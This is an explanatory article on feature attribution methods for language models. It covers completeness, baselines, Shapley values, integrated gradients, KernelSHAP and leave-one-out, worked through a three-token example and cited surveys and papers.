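# Completeness and sentence-level aggregation in neural network feature attribution

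## What an attribution is, and why the unit of text matters

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model. An attribution method scores each part of the input, called a feature, by how much it contributed to that output. For text inputs, the features are usually words or pieces of words, and software usually shows the scores as a heatmap, with a darker background behind the pieces that scored higher. If a classifier labels a friendly review negative, a developer can use the heatmap to see which words contributed most to the error.

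There are dozens of such methods, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that differ between methods and that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Two methods can both work as designed and still disagree because they measure different things, so precise definitions matter.

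### From text to one number

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that no list of whole words can cover everything, because the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text. A tokenizer, the program that splits up the text, instead learns a vocabulary of frequent character strings. The common algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until it has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words end up as one token and rarer words as several.

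Tokenizers can split words in odd places. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence but as two, "Any" and "how", at the start. Jurafsky and Martin also run a Spanish recipe through it, and 16 words become 33 tokens. It splits *hondo* ("deep") into "h" and "ondo", and readers have no intuition for how much a fragment like "ondo" mattered.

Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands of them) that the model looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Training sets the numbers in the table. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, the embeddings pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to the list of numbers at each position in the text.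 An attention block adds information from other positions, and a feedforward block then adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

Attention is a major reason attribution is hard, because it mixes information between tokens. After the first layer, the numbers at the position of "boring" in "never boring" can already include information from "never". The effect of one token depends on which other tokens are present, and no step of the calculation records each token's effect separately.

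An attribution method also needs a single number to explain, the output score, written f(x) for an input x. A text classifier produces one score per class, and *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses the score of the winning class. A model that generates text can also serve as a classifier. In a later draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give it the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The output score could then be the logit of "positive", or the logarithm of its probability. When the output to explain is several tokens long, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds up the tokens' log-probabilities. (Captum is an open-source attribution library from Meta.) The choice of score matters because a word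 that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" by the same amount changes the logit of "positive" but not which of the two is more probable.

### Baselines, missing tokens and gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a function f, an input x = (x1, ..., xn) and a baseline input x′, an attribution is a list of numbers (a1, ..., an), where ai is the contribution of feature xi to f(x) relative to x′. The baseline is a reference input that stands for "nothing present". The paper argues for using one on the grounds that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

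Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for images. For text they recommend setting every embedding to zero, though they concede that no real text gives the network this input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents unimportance in the limit. This seems reasonable, but only as a rule of thumb, and other researchers choose different baselines. Zafar and colleagues replace the missing token with the vocabulary's "unknown" token. Miglani and colleagues prefer realistic substitutes. For a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, their baseline is Sarah, a doctor in Seattle. The score for "Palm Coast" then measures the effect of Palm Coast relative to Seattle, rather than relative to zero embeddings.

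With a baseline, we can define what the model would output if only some of the features were present. The value function, v, gives this output for every subset of features. In its simplest form, v(S) is the output score when the features in the subset S keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. It equals f(x) when every feature is present and f(x′) when none are.

Sarpong and Commey list two other common forms of the value function. One averages the output over many baselines drawn from some distribution. The other averages the output over inputs that are plausible given the features in S, so "Palm" would mostly appear with words that actually follow it. The two forms agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a text are not. Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice for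 the methods that rely on it.

A gradient is the list of derivatives of the output score, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly, so no feature has to be treated as missing. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the gradient to the coefficients of a linear model, which also shows why it is not yet a contribution. If f(x) = 3·x, the gradient is 3 whether x is 0 or 100, but compared with x = 0, x adds nothing to the output in the first case and 300 in the second. Ferrando and colleagues accordingly describe the gradient as capturing the model's sensitivity to each element of the input.

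In text, the input numbers are embedding dimensions, so a token with a 4,000-number embedding has 4,000 derivatives, which must be combined into a single score. A common method is to take the norm of the vector of derivatives. A gradient-based token score is therefore already an aggregate, even before token scores are combined into sentence scores.

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, while evaluating a value function only requires running the model on altered inputs and reading the score.

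### Why anyone wants scores for sentences

The simplest reason is length. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) present a tool built at Google for finding faults in prompts. They write that a long prompt has hundreds or thousands of tokens, few of which match the units people think in. The problem is worse with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reasoning traces from a mid-sized model on hard mathematics problems. The average trace had 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences. Bogdan and colleagues also argue that a sentence often coincides with one step of reasoning, whereas a paragraph is more likely to combine several.

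The Google tool adds up the token scores within each word, sentence or paragraph and colours the larger piece. In one illustration, a developer has written a prompt for recommending dishes that includes three examples of good recommendations. The model then recommends quiche Lorraine to a customer who cannot eat eggs. The sentence heatmap highlights a line in the second example, which correctly notes that an onion soup contains onions, which that example's customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copy-and-paste error, and the developer fixes it. This is an illustration and not a user trial, but the fault would probably take longer to spot among several hundred separately coloured tokens.

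A second complaint is that the highlighted tokens are scattered. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows film reviews with the top 10% of tokens marked for each attribution method. In a positive review, the paper's own method marks "engrossing" and "never boring". Several other methods tend to mark isolated words, such as "positive" in a review that the model classified as negative, and can miss the phrase that explains the classification. These are a few selected examples, so they illustrate the problem but can't establish how common it is. Zafar and colleagues, who proposed scoring sentences instead of tokens, also note that highlighted tokens are often repetitive and far apart, so readers have to reconstruct the context themselves.

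People who mark evidence by hand also tend to work in larger units. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) gathers datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. In most of these datasets they marked whole sentences, though in one they marked shorter spans. Checking a token heatmap against such marks requires converting one into the other.

The last reason is that many attribution methods delete pieces of the input and measure how the output score changes, and deleting single tokens can leave unnatural text. Miglani and colleagues point out that replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a Florida city that does not exist, and the model's response to that city may not reflect how it handled the real one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects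 of many such deletions, to sentences instead of tokens because deleting single tokens breaks the syntax and adds noise. Deleting a whole sentence leaves the remaining text grammatical, though a later pronoun may lose its referent.

A sentence can still be too coarse a unit. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users draw their own boundaries. In its main example, a restaurant serves only steak tartare and a customer will not eat raw meat. GPT-4o mini reads descriptions of both and rightly declines to recommend the restaurant. The two relevant sentences scored highest, but the scores could not show whether the model had picked up the crucial detail that tartare was the *only* dish, because that detail shared a sentence with other material. After the user split the sentences into phrases, the important phrases stood out, and a measure of how well the scores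 predict the effect of deletions rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

In a follow-up, four experts compared groupings that people had made in the tool with the output of two automatic methods, and picked the human groupings as most helpful 64% of the time. The sample is small, but the result fits the example. The useful unit is sometimes a clause, and it varies with the text.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes two ways to score a unit of text, such as a sentence. The first method scores each token and then combines the results. The paper averages the token scores, while the Google tool adds them. The second method treats the sentence as a single feature and deletes or replaces it whole. The two methods can differ in their results as well as their speed.

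### Three tokens in two sentences

A function small enough to work out by hand is a good place to test that. Take a text of three tokens, where tokens 1 and 2 form sentence A and token 3 forms sentence B. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token is a single number instead of an embedding: 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The output score is

f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3

The baseline is all zeros, with a score of 0, and the input is all ones, with a score of 2 + 6 = 8. Three tokens have eight subsets, so the whole value function fits in a short table.

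| Tokens present | Output score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |

Token 1 adds 2 to the output score regardless of which other tokens are present. The remaining 6 appears only when all three tokens are present. It is an interaction, a part of the output score that belongs to a combination of features rather than to any single one. This interaction crosses the sentence boundary because it needs both tokens of sentence A and the one token of sentence B.

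The function is artificial, but its structure is not unusual. In the restaurant prompt, the fact about the menu and the fact about the customer are in different sentences. A model that reasons correctly needs both, because neither alone is a reason to say no.

It is clear which token should get the 2, but the function does not determine how to divide the 6, so any method that assigns scores to single tokens needs its own rule for dividing it. This raises two questions about any such method. Do its scores for the three tokens add up to 8, the output score minus the score at the baseline (a property known as completeness)? And do the scores of tokens 1 and 2 add up to the score that sentence A would have received as a single feature?

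## Completeness: what it requires and what it leaves open

In symbols, completeness means that

a1 + a2 + ... + an = f(x) − f(x′)

For the three tokens above, scores of 4, 2 and 2 are complete, and so are 8, 0 and 0. Scores of 8, 6 and 6 are not, because they add up to 20 instead of 8. A method counts as complete only if the equation holds for every model and input it can handle.

### What the scores add up to

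Some methods divide f(x) itself, without subtracting the baseline output. For example, the one-feature model f(x) = 3x + 5 outputs 11 at x = 2 and 5 at the baseline x = 0. A method that is complete in the usual sense gives x a score of 6. A method that divides all 11 must also assign the other 5, which comes from the constant term and does not depend on x.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that this problem is general. Most lists of requirements for attribution methods include the dummy axiom, under which a feature that has no effect on the model's output must get a score of 0. If a model outputs 5 for every input, none of its features has any effect, so no method can satisfy both the dummy axiom, which requires every score to be 0, and completeness, which requires the scores to add up to 5.

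One solution is to score the model's constants separately. Neural networks contain many of these, called bias terms, and the FullGrad method gives them their own scores. In the example, x gets 6, the bias term gets 5, and the total is 11. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called CAFE that does something similar, partly so that users can see when a prediction comes mostly from the bias terms and not from the input.

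Giving bias terms their own scores isn't always equivalent to subtracting the baseline output. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. If f(x) = ReLU(x − 1), the output is 2 at x = 3 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so the usual definition of completeness gives x a score of 2. FullGrad instead gives x a score of 3 and the bias term a score of −1, which also sum to 2.

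The last variant replaces the single baseline with an average, so the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's mean output over some set of inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. A model outputs x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the mean output is 1/2. For the input (1, 1), the scores must add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

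Janzing and colleagues divide this total of 1/2 with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. If the value function fills in a missing x1 with values that are plausible given x2, then knowing x2 is as good as knowing x1, and each feature gets 1/4. If it fills in x1 regardless of x2, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. Both sets of scores are complete, so completeness gives no grounds for choosing between them. Janzing and colleagues recommend the second value function because the first gives half the credit to x2, which the model never uses.

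### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The total also depends on which number serves as the output score. Suppose the three-token function f from the previous section gives the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" in a two-class classifier. The probability of "positive" is then 1/(1 + e^(−f)). At the baseline, f is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

The table splits each total between token 1 alone and the interaction.

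| Output score | Baseline | Token 1 only | All three tokens | Token 1 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 8 | 25% | 75% |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.9997 | 76% | 24% |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.0003 | 82% | 18% |

The model and the text are the same in every row, but the proportions are nearly reversed. Probabilities can't go above 1, so once token 1 has raised the probability to 0.88, there is little left for the interaction to add.

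Converting logits to probabilities can also create an interaction that the logits don't have. Suppose two tokens each add 3 to the logit difference, whether or not the other is present. Either one alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.953, a gain of 0.453. Together they raise it to 0.998, a gain of 0.498. The separate gains add up to 0.905, so a complete method has to account for an interaction of about −0.41 that comes entirely from the conversion.

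Dejl and colleagues leave out this last step and explain logits, citing an earlier argument that these explanations are more intuitive. Logits seem a sensible default for asking how the evidence in a text adds up. Someone who wants to know what moved the classifier from undecided to confident has good reason to use probabilities. In either case, the reader of a heatmap needs to know whether its scores divide up a logit or a probability.

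### Other names, and other meanings

Completeness has several names, which Sarpong and Commey match up. Game theorists call it efficiency, because the players' shares use up everything the team earned. The developers of SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, call it local accuracy and rearrange the equation so that the baseline's output score plus all the attributions equals f(x). In DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline, it is called summation-to-delta, where delta is the difference to be explained. Conservation is the layer-by-layer form, in which each layer passes back the same total it received, so the total at the input equals the total at the output.

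"Completeness" also has meanings in interpretability that don't involve adding up scores. Researchers who explain models with human concepts, such as stripes or wheels, call a set of concepts complete if those concepts alone are enough to reproduce the model's predictions. Others borrow "soundness and completeness" from logic. Roughly, they call a method complete if it can find convincing evidence in the input for what the model predicted, and sound if it can't find equally convincing evidence for anything else.

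### Which methods are complete

Sarpong and Commey also tabulate which methods satisfy which axioms, and two of their verdicts on completeness need correcting. In one table they mark gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by its feature's value, as complete only for linear models. But f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) is not linear, and at (3, 1) the products are 6 and −1, which add up to the output of 5. The same holds for any ReLU network without bias terms, because doubling its input doubles its output.

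They also list layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, as satisfying completeness without qualification. It does so only if every layer passes on the full amount it receives. Some versions of the rules assign a share to the bias terms, and a common version adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which slightly changes the total at each layer.

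| Method | How it scores a feature | Complete? | Total, or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivative of the output score | No | |
| SmoothGrad | gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input | No | |
| Gradient × input | derivative times the feature's value | Conditional | holds for linear models and for ReLU networks without bias terms |
| Integrated gradients | gradient averaged on a straight line from the baseline, times the feature's change | Yes | f(x) − f(x′), if the gradient exists almost everywhere on the line |
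| Expected gradients | integrated gradients averaged over many baselines | Yes | f(x) minus the mean baseline output, apart from sampling error |
| DeepLIFT | difference from the baseline, passed back through the layers | Yes | f(x) − f(x′), if every operation in the network has a rule that preserves the difference |
| Relevance propagation | output score, passed back through the layers | Conditional | f(x), if bias terms and added constants absorb nothing |
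| FullGrad | gradient × input, with separate scores for bias terms | Yes | f(x), counting the bias terms |
| CAFE | separate positive and negative scores, also for bias terms | Yes | counts the bias terms separately |
| Shapley values | average effect of adding the feature | Yes | score with all features minus score with none |
| KernelSHAP | estimate of Shapley values by regression | Yes | same total, which the regression imposes as a constraint |
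| Leave-one-out | drop in the output score when the feature goes | Conditional | holds if the features do not interact |
| LIME | coefficient in a linear model fitted to many deletions | Conditional | holds if the fitted model is exact for the full input and for the baseline |
| Attention weights | weight that the model places on a position | No | weights add up to 1 whatever the output score is |

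The condition on integrated gradients is mild, but it can fail. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example f = max(x1, x2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, and the derivatives of the maximum don't exist where the features are equal, so integrated gradients is undefined. Software also replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so in practice completeness holds only approximately.

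### The case for completeness

The argument for requiring completeness starts with the units of attribution scores. A gradient-based heatmap might give one word 0.02 and another 0.05, with no clear unit for either number. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness gives meaning to both the size and the sign of a score. A score of 3 then means that the feature contributed 3 to the change from f(x′) to f(x), and a negative score means that the feature lowered the output. I think this argument holds for the total but is weaker for individual scores, because whether 3 is correct depends on the method's rule for dividing the total, and completeness does not specify that rule.

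Common units also let a developer compare scores across texts. If the scores for two texts are both in logits, a developer can compare a word in one text with a word in the other, or add up the scores of the words in a sentence to get a total in logits. This works only if the baseline and the output score stay the same. Percentages of the total are harder to interpret when scores have opposite signs. If two words score 10 and −8, the total is 2, so their shares are 500% and −400%.

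A further argument for completeness is that it prevents a method from overlooking the only feature that changed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this requirement as Sensitivity(a), which says that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature's score can't be 0. Plain gradients can fail this requirement because the output may be flat around the input even though it changed a lot between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey write that any complete method meets it, since the scores have to add up to something other than 0.

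Completeness alone does not guarantee that a token receives the entire output difference when it is the only one that differs from the baseline. A method that always gives the entire difference to the first token is complete, but if only the third token differs, the third token still gets nothing. The guarantee also requires missingness, which says that features with the same value in the input and the baseline get a score of 0. The entire difference must then go to the third token. Most complete methods in the table satisfy missingness, so they usually do give the entire difference to the only token that changed.

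### Complete attributions that explain nothing

Many worthless methods are complete. One gives everything to the first token. Another gives every token an equal share, which is 8/3 each for the three-token function. A third draws random numbers and rescales them to add up to 8. If the draw is 3, 1 and 6, the sum is 10, so multiplying by 0.8 gives complete scores of 2.4, 0.8 and 4.8. Scores of 1000, −992 and 0 are also complete.

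Completeness is a single equation, so for a prompt of 1,000 tokens it leaves 999 of the scores free. Multiplying every score by the same positive number keeps the tokens in the same order, so almost any ranking, good or bad, can be given scores that satisfy completeness. If a complete method's scores add up to the required total, that shows that the software works, but not whether the method found the right tokens.

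Attributions can be complete even if they are all zero. Dejl and colleagues describe a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2), where x1 means that the patient has chest pain and x2 that the pain gets worse with breathing, which suggests that the heart is not the cause. The output is 0 with both symptoms and with neither. Integrated gradients gives each symptom 0, which satisfies completeness, even though the output would have been 0.9 without the second symptom. Shapley values give 0.45 and −0.45, which are also complete and much more useful.

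Dejl and colleagues estimate that on average 49% of neurons in the simple feedforward networks they studied are involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss. These networks processed tabular data rather than text, so the figure may not hold for language models. However, a review that praises something and then retracts the praise has the same structure as these conflicts.

Other axioms rule out most of the unreasonable answers. Linearity requires that if a model is the sum of two functions, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The three-token function is the sum of 2·x1 and 6·x1·x2·x3. Completeness and the dummy axiom assign 2 to token 1 and nothing to the others for the first part. The tokens play identical roles in the second part, so a symmetry axiom assigns 2 to each. Shapley values and integrated gradients both produce the resulting totals of 4, 2 and 2.

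Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, and integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3. Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry, so these axioms don't determine a unique method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add another axiom, that no score may be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, any method that satisfies this together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom is an average over paths from the baseline to the input, and different paths can divide the same total differently.

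Singling out integrated gradients requires further conditions. One of the four characterizations considers only methods that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction. It then requires symmetry and scores that stay the same when a feature changes units, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. These conditions are reasonable, but someone who prefers Shapley values can reasonably reject the restriction to one path. The original paper on integrated gradients claimed that a shorter list of conditions was enough to single out the method, but later work found counterexamples.

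### What nobody can infer from complete scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for complete and linear methods, we can't reliably infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of 0 that the feature doesn't matter. People often make both inferences.

Three models with one feature are enough to see why. In each case the baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

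- f(x) = x, which is rising at the input
- f(x) = min(2x, 1), which is flat at the input
- f(x) = min(3x, 2 − x), which is falling at the input

All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, a complete method must give it a score of 1 in each case. A user therefore can't determine from the score whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, but can determine this from the gradient, which is 1, 0 and −1 in the three cases.

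The theorem generalizes this to many features. A user who sees only the attribution wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature moves by at most some distance δ from its current value, such as "rising" and "falling". For each description, the user's worst-case success rate is how often they are right on the least favourable model for which that description is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two rates add up to at most 1. A coin toss achieves a total of 1, with a rate of 0.5 for each.

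The proof assumes that the feature can take values on both sides of its current one and that the baseline places some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do. One can then keep the model's behaviour near the input and change the function around the baseline until the attribution takes any chosen value. Linearity lets the proof treat a function of one feature separately from the rest.

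The theorem in this paper is about what a user can conclude from integrated gradients and SHAP scores. Both methods satisfy the two axioms in question. Sarpong and Commey summarize the paper as making a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image features were single pixels, which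 makes the test hard for any method.

The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most methods recover the model's behaviour. It also does not rule out that extra knowledge about the training data or the learning algorithm could help. Finally, it concerns small changes around the input, whereas people who explain text more often ask what would happen if a word or sentence were missing. That question compares the input with the baseline, so the argument about bending the function near the baseline does not apply.

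Even when scores are complete, a token's score can differ from the change in output when that token is deleted. In the three-token function, token 2 scores 2, but deleting it lowers the output from 8 to 2, a drop of 6. Grouping tokens into sentences doesn't help predict the effects of small input changes either, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of features.

One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on altered inputs to find out. This can take many runs. For example, with a limit on how steep the model can be, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of the cases where a model reacts to 5% changes in ten features.

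### Are the axioms too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the axioms themselves. They argue that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom must produce something close to gradient × input, whose weaknesses are well known. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and the dummy axiom give that feature the whole difference and every other feature zero. A smooth model is approximately linear around any chosen point, and linearity allows the linear part to be treated one feature at a time, so each feature's score for that part is its gradient times its change from the baseline. They then prove a limit on the size of the attribution of the remaining, curved part.

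That limit is L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M measures the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the attribution can react to a small change in the model's outputs. If the model is linear, M is 0 and the match is exact. Otherwise the limit can be very loose. For the three-token function, gradient × input gives 8, 6 and 6, which add up to 20, 12 more than the total for any complete method. With thousands of embedding dimensions and a strongly curved model, the limit may be so large that it guarantees very little about how close an attribution is to gradient × input.

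The theorem also requires L to be finite, and for integrated gradients it isn't. The function f = 0.01·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but for the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 10 and −10. A faster oscillation would make the scores arbitrarily large. So the theorem does not cover integrated gradients, the best-known method it is meant to address, though it does cover Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

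Their second objection is harder to dismiss. Completeness conflicts with the natural requirement that a feature get a score of 0 if the model ignores it near the input. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x1 is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, with x1 far above 0 at the input and below 0 at the baseline. Small changes to the input don't affect the output, so this requirement would make all scores 0, but completeness requires them to add up to 1. A complete method therefore has to give credit for changes in the output that happen far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues exploit the same conflict.

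The case that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn made two years earlier suggests a reply. If scores are meant to account for the whole change from the baseline, then they should include distant changes, and agreeing with gradient × input on a linear model is correct. Giving up the axioms also has drawbacks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity, choose scores for simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build up all other models from these. In their introductory example, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. If the model always outputs 5, both features get a score of 5 even though neither affects the output.

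## Removing features: Shapley values, leave-one-out and LIME

Attribution methods that remove parts of the text and compare the output scores need no gradients, so they work on a commercial model whose weights are secret, as long as it returns probabilities. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods of this kind. Each combines three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to explain, and how to turn the measured changes into one score per feature.

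### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For text, the method starts from an empty input and adds the tokens one at a time, each in its original position. A token's marginal gain is the change in the output score when it is added, and this change depends on which tokens are already present. The token's Shapley value is its average marginal gain over every possible order of adding the tokens.

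The three-token function 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2·x3 has six orders:

| Order of arrival | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Average** | **4** | **2** | **2** | **8** |

The last token added gets the interaction of 6, because all three tokens are present only then. Each token is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 2 from the interaction on average.

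Every row adds up to 8 because the intermediate scores cancel. For the order 1, 2, 3, the gains are

[v(1) − v(∅)] + [v(1,2) − v(1)] + [v(1,2,3) − v(1,2)] = v(1,2,3) − v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The same cancellation happens in any order and for any number of tokens, and always leaves the score with everything present minus the score with nothing present. Averaging rows that have the same sum doesn't change the sum, so Shapley values are complete for every model.

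The proof also works when orders are weighted unequally, so any weighted average over orders is complete, as *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) points out. For example, using only reading order gives scores of 2, 0 and 6, but tokens 2 and 3 then get different scores even though they play identical roles in the function. Weighting all orders equally gives them the same score.

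A second formula gives the same numbers without listing orders. For n tokens, the score of token i is

ai = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Sarpong and Commey explain the weight by counting. The tokens of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining tokens can arrive after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing by all n! orders gives the probability that exactly the tokens in S are there when i arrives. For token 1, the four subsets ∅, {2}, {3} and {2, 3} have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and gains of 2, 2, 2 and 8, so the result is again 4.

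Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a third form, which is the easiest to reason with. Any value function splits into parts, one for each combination of features, and the Shapley value divides each part equally among the features in that combination. Here the parts are 2 for token 1 alone and 6 for all three tokens together.

This form also explains Shapley's uniqueness theorem: for a given value function, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom determine how each part is divided, as they did for the 2 and the 6, and linearity lets us add the results. The theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients, because that method also uses the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input, which isn't part of the value function.

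### Estimates that are complete and wrong

A text of n tokens has 2^n subsets. Zafar and colleagues call exact calculation infeasible at around 30 features, which have over a billion subsets. Software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample, often of random token orders.

The scores from each sampled order are complete, so the estimate is complete after a single order. If the sample consists of the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, the estimated scores are 2, 0 and 6. They add up to 8, but token 2 gets nothing and token 3 gets three times its correct score.

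Sampling more orders reduces the error slowly. Token 2 contributes 6 in a third of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its contribution has a standard deviation of about 2.8. After 100 random orders the typical error is about 0.28, and halving it takes 400 orders. The estimates sum to exactly 8 however many orders are sampled, so the sum can't be used to decide when to stop.

KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), estimates Shapley values by regression instead. It looks for a simple formula, a constant plus one score for each token present, that comes close to the model's output on many subsets. The weight of a subset with k of the n tokens is

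(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the formula has to match the model exactly on the empty text and the full text. In practice the software imposes two constraints: the constant must equal v(∅), and the scores must add up to the full score minus v(∅). The second constraint is completeness.

In the three-token example, the six remaining subsets all have the same weight, and the best formula that satisfies the constraints has scores of 4, 2 and 2. It fits rather badly, predicting 4 for token 1 alone, where the model outputs 2, and 4 for tokens 2 and 3 together, where the model outputs 0. Its predictions are too high for all six partial texts because a formula without interactions can only reach 8 on the full text by overshooting on the partial ones.

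Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, observe that running the model on only the empty and full inputs is enough to satisfy the constraints, while exact Shapley values need all 2^n subsets. With only token 1 alone and token 2 alone in the sample, KernelSHAP also returns 2, 0 and 6. Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that almost all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They reduce this variation by pairing every sampled subset with its complement, the subset of all the other features, and show how to estimate the remaining uncertainty.

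### Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value

A feature's leave-one-out score, also called occlusion, is the drop in the output score when that feature alone is removed. Computing the scores for n features takes only n + 1 runs of the model. For the three tokens, the scores are 8, 6 and 6, which add up to 20.

The excess comes from the interaction. Removing any one of the three tokens eliminates the interaction's full contribution of 6, so leave-one-out counts it three times, for a total of 2 + 3·6 = 20. In general, leave-one-out counts an interaction once for each feature involved.

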